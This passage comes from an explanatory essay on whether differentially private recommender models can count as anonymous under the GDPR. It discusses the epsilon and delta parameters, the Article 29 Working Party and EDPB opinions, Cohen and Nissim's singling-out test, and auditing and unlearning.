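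They cite no authority for the premise that deleting the key counts as erasure. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB describes encryption as "by its very nature, intended to be reversible" and distinguishes it from anonymisation. Anyone relying on encryption must consider whether others could decrypt the data without the key, for example by breaking the cipher. The premise could still be right, since a firm that has destroyed every copy of the key no longer intends to reverse the encryption, and the EDPB accepts that well-implemented encryption can support anonymisation. But leftover encrypted data would have to pass much the same test as a model, so it is a weak precedent for the model.

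The conclusion about δ does not depend on the analogy. According to the same draft, the likelihood of identifying someone need only be "insignificant in reality", not zero, and a chance of 3 in 10³⁹ surely qualifies. In one respect δ is even safer than a deleted key, because advances in codebreaking may one day expose the encrypted data, but more computing power would not change δ.

The analogy does not support any particular ε, though. Apart from the tiny chance of failure, encrypted data reveal practically nothing without the key, which corresponds to an ε of about zero. A differentially private model may reveal something about each customer, up to the limit that ε sets, even when nothing fails, so someone who accepts the argument about δ could still reject an ε of 9, or even of 1.

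A δ near 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, would be unsafe. A firm could go through its customer list, publish each person's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise publish nothing. This would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, because adding or removing one person changes the output only with probability δ. With a million customers and a δ of one in a million, the firm would expose one customer on average, and at least one with a probability of 63%. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, and a re-identification technique can succeed even if it works against just one person. At a δ of one in ten billion, the chance of exposing anyone falls to about one in 10,000.

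In ordinary private training, when the noise gives someone less protection than ε specifies, the shortfall is usually small. But the definition of differential privacy also permits large shortfalls, so a firm that relies on the definition alone should keep δ far below 1/n.

### Cummings's later work

Cummings has since become more cautious about what differential privacy can do on its own. In *Centering Policy and Practice*, Cummings and Sarathy (2024) write that it is "not always the best approach" and call for research on alternatives. One of their reasons is that people often care more about absolute risk than about the relative risk that ε limits. Relative risk is how much more an attacker can learn about someone because her data were included, while absolute risk is the chance that the attacker ends up knowing her secret at all. For example, census totals can help someone guess a person's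 race from a surname. Advocates of differential privacy do not count this as a violation, but the person may.

The distinction matters for the GDPR because the likelihood of identifying someone is an absolute risk, which a firm cannot derive from ε without also estimating what attackers know beforehand. A large ε may be harmless where the initial risk is very small, a point Nanayakkara and Hullman make about relative risk in general. Cummings and Sarathy also note that privacy law deals with reasonable adversaries, while differential privacy guards against the worst possible one. An ε that seems too large in theory might therefore pass the legal test. Advocates of differential privacy reply that any assumption about the limits of an attacker's knowledge may fail as more data become available.

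*Attaxonomy* offers a way to describe realistic attackers by what they can see, already know and want. Its case study is a set of artificial birth records that Israel's Ministry of Health released in February 2024. The ministry generated them under differential privacy from about 166,000 real births, at a total ε of 9.98. The designers had set a ceiling of 10 because it lay in the middle of the range used in earlier projects. Cummings and colleagues object that those projects dealt with very different data, so their values are a poor guide to the risk to mothers in Israel. They suggest that the designers could instead have tested or calculated what specific attackers would gain. For example, a health organisation that already holds complete records for part of the population might try to reconstruct the rest. A chain of baby shops might want to know how many children a customer has, and a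 curious neighbour might look for one particular birth. They prove upper limits on the chance of success for the neighbour, who has no records to start from.

If a firm relies on differential privacy when asking customers for consent, it also has to explain the protection. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles studied such explanations in *"I need a better description"* (2021). According to Cummings and Sarathy's summary, the usual descriptions do not enable people to make an informed decision about sharing their data. The study recommends either teaching people to understand these descriptions, which others have found difficult, or using short, standard labels like those on food.

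Cummings and Sarathy find "a considerable lack of guidance" on choosing ε. They support a proposal by Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan for a public register of deployments. Each organisation would state its ε per item, how fast its total ε grows, how much privacy loss it allows before it stops using the data, and its reasons. If Apple had published such an entry, nobody would have had to reverse-engineer its software to get this information. Cummings and Sarathy also want audits, because a person who sees one random output cannot tell whether the firm added the right amount of noise. They leave open what recourse people should have if it did not.

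*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps organisations assess suppliers' claims. In its announcement, NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. No value of ε supports such an absolute promise. The guidelines describe common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice, which a buyer could use to question such a vendor. They have no legal force in Europe, where regulators have not set an official value for ε.

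## How European regulators and scholars have treated differential privacy

When Cummings and Desai gave their talk in October 2018, European regulators had already published a view of differential privacy, which the paper does not cite. It came from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that the EDPB replaced that year. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques, the Working Party asked which of three risks each technique leaves open: singling out, linkability and inference. Linkability means being able to connect two records about the same person or group. Inference means deducing one of a person's attributes, with significant probability, from others. Some of its answers:

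| Technique | Is singling out still a risk? | Is linkability? | Is inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding noise to records | Yes | May not | May not |
| k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not |

Under k-anonymity, a controller makes details such as ages and postcodes less precise until at least k people share each combination. Of the seven techniques rated, only differential privacy received no "yes".

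### The original data as an obstacle

The Working Party attached a condition that made the rating almost useless to a firm like the one in the 2018 paper. It had in mind a controller that keeps its original data and gives outsiders noisy answers to their questions. It held that such a controller can identify people in the answers, so the answers are personal data. The Working Party also said it is a mistake to think the answers are anonymous for the outsiders who receive them while the controller can still identify people.

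A recommender firm that receives an erasure request deletes one customer's row and keeps millions of others because it needs them to retrain its model. Under the Working Party's rule, that model would be personal data however small ε was. To avoid that, the firm would have to delete all its records after training.

Cummings and Desai could have answered that a model is an aggregate. The Working Party accepted that aggregation can make data anonymous. Its example was the statistic that a route has 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays, but in that case the controller had deleted the raw data.

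Cummings and Desai could have based a better answer on the erasure request itself. Once the firm has deleted a customer's row, it can no longer look her up in the original data, so the Working Party's reason applies only to the customers who remain. The GDPR might still cover the model because of them, but the model might contain nothing about her that the firm would have to erase. This is a weaker claim than they make for the model, but it would be enough to answer her request.

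### A mathematical test for singling out

The Working Party gave no mathematical basis for its ratings. In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2020) tried to provide one for singling out, the only means of identification that Recital 26 names.

They start from a description that fits exactly one person in a dataset. Preventing every such description is impossible, even for a controller that publishes nothing. If a dataset contains 365 randomly chosen people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with a probability of about 37%. In general, a description that fits a random person with probability w fits exactly one of n people with probability

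n · w · (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack as successful only if the attacker isolates someone much more often than blind guessing would. They focus mainly on descriptions so specific that they would almost never fit anyone in the dataset by chance, such as a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March.

Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim prove that k-anonymity does not prevent singling-out attacks. To keep the data useful, typical k-anonymity algorithms describe each group of k people as specifically as they can, so hardly anyone outside the group fits the description. The attacker adds a random condition that each member meets with a probability of 1/k. The combined description is extremely specific, and about 37% of the time it fits exactly one member of the group.

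Differential privacy does prevent them, and the reason follows from its definition. If a customer's record were not in the data, the attacker's description could not depend on it and would fit her only with probability w. Including her record raises that to at most exp(ε)·w + δ. For n customers whose records are statistically independent, the chance of isolating anyone is therefore at most

n · (exp(ε) · w + δ)

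Suppose a dataset covers a million customers and a description fits a random person with a probability of one in a trillion. A blind guess then has a one in a million chance of isolating someone. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits an attacker's chance to 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and 0.8% at ε = 9. At ε = 14 the limit exceeds 1, so it provides no protection. Cohen and Nissim's theorem concerns what happens as datasets grow and descriptions become rarer, so it holds for any fixed ε and does not help a firm choose one.

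These results contradict the table in which the Working Party judged that k-anonymity eliminates the risk of singling out but was less sure that differential privacy does. Cohen and Nissim urge regulators to reconsider that assessment, and Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) made the same case in a law journal.

They do not conclude that differentially private data are anonymous. In their view, any technique that claims to anonymise data must prevent singling out, but this may not be enough, because linkage and inference remain possible. Their test is deliberately lenient. It assumes that the records are independent of each other and that the attacker knows nothing about the people in the dataset beyond what the controller releases. Two releases can each pass the test and still expose someone when combined. For example, one might reveal an encryption key derived from the data, and the other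 a record encrypted with that key. Differential privacy does not fail in this way, because the privacy losses of several releases add up to a known total.

### Inference with and without one person's data

Inference is the hardest of the three risks for a recommender system, whose purpose is to infer what people like. Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, argue that the Working Party's definition of inference is unworkable. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung cancer, anyone who knows that Bob smokes can infer that his risk is higher, whether or not he took part. Under a strict reading of the definition, the study's results would not be anonymous, and neither would any other useful finding. Allowing observers to learn a small amount does not solve the problem, because a surprising result greatly changes what they believe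 about many people.

Cohen and colleagues would instead compare the results with a person's data to the results without it. Bob's higher risk would then not count against the study, since the study would have found the same link without his data. They derive eleven properties that a sensible rule on anonymisation should have and test several definitions against them. Of the three definitions of inference they compare, only differential privacy has all eleven.

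That result follows partly from their choice of comparison, which is the one differential privacy is based on, and co-author Kobbi Nissim helped invent the technique. The smoking example does not depend on it, though, and is a serious objection to the 2014 definition. Cohen and colleagues also say that other techniques could satisfy their principles. They would treat a release as unrelated to someone if it depends only "slightly" on that person's data, but they set no figure for "slightly".

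Differential privacy is also difficult to compare with the legal standard. According to *Anonymization*, a review of the field, differential privacy is a property of the process that produces a release, whereas anonymity in law is a property of the data and often depends on the context. Cohen and colleagues defend looking at the process, using the example of a program that prints "Alice is tall" whatever data it receives. The output alone seems to disclose something about Alice, but it discloses nothing if nobody used her data to write the program.

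### AI models in the 2024 opinion

In 2024, European authorities considered whether a trained model is itself personal data, a question Cummings and Desai had raised. Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data. If that were right, erasure requests would not apply to these models, and no one would need differential privacy to keep them.

The Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position in September, and the EDPB answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. It wrote that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities must examine each case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data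 directly from the model and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Both tests take account of all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB says that a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training data is never anonymous, and gives the example of a model that imitates one person's voice. This position could affect many recommender systems, because a common design stores a list of numbers representing each customer's tastes. The design that Cummings and Desai propose avoids this problem because the shared model has no part reserved for any one customer.

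The EDPB lists differential privacy among the training methods that authorities should examine, and introduces its point about these methods with the word "crucially", but it adds that the presence or absence of any item on its list is not conclusive. Using differential privacy is therefore not enough to prove anonymity, and a firm may be able to prove it by other means. The list also includes regularisation, which reduces overfitting. Regularisation deserves less weight, because Carlini and colleagues found that dropout, a common form of it, had no effect on the memorisation of a number they had planted in the training data.

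The controller also has to document its claim that the model is anonymous. The EDPB expects records of the attackers the controller considered, the measures it took, and who tested the model and how. If an authority cannot confirm the claim from these records, it may find that the controller has breached its duty of accountability. For a differentially private model, the records would presumably have to include ε, δ and the reasons for choosing them.

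A firm whose model is anonymous can keep it after an erasure request. According to the European Data Protection Board, the GDPR also does not apply to later use of such a model, even if the firm trained it unlawfully, as long as that use involves no personal data.

### Anonymous for whom?

The Working Party had treated differentially private answers as personal data for everyone as long as the controller could identify people. The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P), a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board. As the EDPB explains in its draft guidelines of July 2026, the same information can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do to identify people.

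The Board nevertheless lost on the important question of its duty to inform people. It had passed on their information without telling them who would receive it, and argued that it did not have to if the recipient could not identify them. The Court held that this duty arises when a controller collects the data, so only the controller's own ability to identify people matters.

The new approach helps a recommender firm most if the firm sells its model. A shop that buys the model but has no access to the training data may hold anonymous information even if the seller does not. But if the shop is likely to pass the model to someone who can identify people, the model is personal data for that recipient, and indirectly for the shop too. Cummings and Desai's firm keeps the model for its own use, so whether the model is anonymous is judged from the firm's own perspective.

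The likelihood of identification must be insignificant, but authorities have disagreed about what this requires. Cohen and colleagues contrast the French authority, which requires identification to be impossible in practice by any means whatsoever, with draft UK guidance that let a controller consider how likely anyone is to attempt identification. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB accepts a likelihood above zero but warns against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and may change.

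### The 2026 draft guidelines

The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026*, updates the Working Party's opinion and replaces its three risks with three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data are anonymous if they meet all three. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the controller has to investigate further.

No Inference is the most important criterion for a trained model. An inference violates it only if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and relies on the released data rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population. In one of the EDPB's examples, the criterion allows a bank to learn from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and to apply this to a new applicant who was not in the records. It would also allow the inference about Bob, so the draft resolves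 the main objection to the 2014 definition.

If nobody can trace how an inference arises, the EDPB suggests comparing two releases produced by the same anonymisation process, one from the original data and one from the same data without anything relating to one man, John Smith. If an inference about him works equally well from both releases, it does not come from his data. If the release from the original data leads to a "significantly different" belief about him, that release relates to him.

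This is almost exactly the comparison in the definition of differential privacy, with A as the training procedure and D and D′ as the neighbouring databases. Yet Brännvall and colleagues point out that the guidelines do not mention differential privacy. The omission is odd, since the Working Party rated the technique in 2014 and the EDPB recommended in 2024 that authorities look for it.

The EDPB's comparison removes all data relating to John Smith, which could include his address in his wife's account or the presents his friends ordered for him, while Cummings and Desai's definition removes only his own data as a user. If other customers' records also describe him, the guarantee for one user is weaker than the EDPB's comparison requires, so the firm would need the looser bound for groups.

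In another respect, differential privacy demands more than the draft does, because it limits every inference that depends on someone's data, including trivial ones. The EDPB also disregards some correct guesses. In its example, someone infers the salaries of all the employees of a large organisation but gets only one right and cannot tell which, and this does not violate the criterion. The noise in differentially private training often leaves an attacker similarly unable to confirm guesses that may be right.

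The EDPB's draft also removes much of the obstacle from 2014 by defining anonymisation as processing that produces anonymous data, "whether or not the original data is deleted". A firm can therefore keep its customer records without automatically making its model personal data. But if the model is anonymous only for other parties, the firm must still treat it as personal data and meet all its GDPR duties.

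It is less clear whether a model can be anonymous for a firm that still has the training data. The comparison of A(D) and A(D′) suggests that it can. A firm that wants to know what a customer watched will look at her record, and a model trained with a small ε adds almost nothing to it, so any inference the firm makes about her would rely on the record rather than the model. The EDPB does not discuss this case, so a firm would be relying on its own reading of the draft.

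Even if the model is anonymous, the firm needs a legal basis for producing it, because training uses personal data. The EDPB presumes that the basis for the earlier processing also covers anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes. A streaming service that trains a recommender for its own customers could probably rely on this presumption. If the data include special categories, such as health information, the firm also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2).

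The EDPB states that it gives no guidance on legal provisions that may require a controller to erase the original data. It notes that anonymising data while keeping the originals does not help a controller meet the limit on how long it may store them. The firm must therefore still delete the customer's row when Article 17 requires it, and the EDPB does not say in its draft whether differential privacy is enough to let the firm leave the model unchanged.

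### When would a guarantee be enough?

Brännvall and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, developed their reply to the EDPB's consultation into a paper. They still worked from the July draft, which they note may change. One of their seven questions is when a guarantee such as differential privacy can show that a release meets the No Inference criterion.

They raise it for what the EDPB calls the simplified approach. A controller may separately assess each party that could obtain the data, or it may use the simplified approach, which ignores the differences between those parties and assumes that someone has whatever means of identification exist. This can lead a controller to treat anonymous data as personal, but it is safer when the controller cannot know who will obtain a release. Differential privacy seems to suit this approach because its bound holds for any recipient, whatever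 that recipient knows.

The answer depends on the parameter values, on whether the guarantee covers one record or all of a person's data, and on how the controller accounts for repeated releases. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set these values, and they add that the right values may depend on context even under the simplified approach. The EDPB has not said, for instance, whether a rise in an observer's belief from 50% to 73%, the most that an ε of 1 permits, would count as "significantly different".

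A mathematical guarantee also holds only if the software implements it correctly. Brännvall and colleagues suggest that authorities could require an audit in which testers add known records to the training data, much as Carlini and colleagues planted a number in their news text, and measure how well an attack detects them. The attack gives a lower limit on what the model leaks, while ε gives an upper limit. But a weak audit can miss a faulty implementation, so testers would first have to show that their method detects leaks of a known size.

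The main alternative for a firm facing an erasure request is unlearning, which means removing a person's influence from a model after training. Exact methods retrain at least part of the model, which takes a lot of computation if the model is large. Approximate methods need less computation, but it is hard to verify that they worked, and removing some people's records can leave others more exposed. Brännvall and colleagues consider it an open question whether firms should prefer unlearning or protection built in during training, such as added noise. They think lawyers should decide whether either would satisfy the right to erasure.
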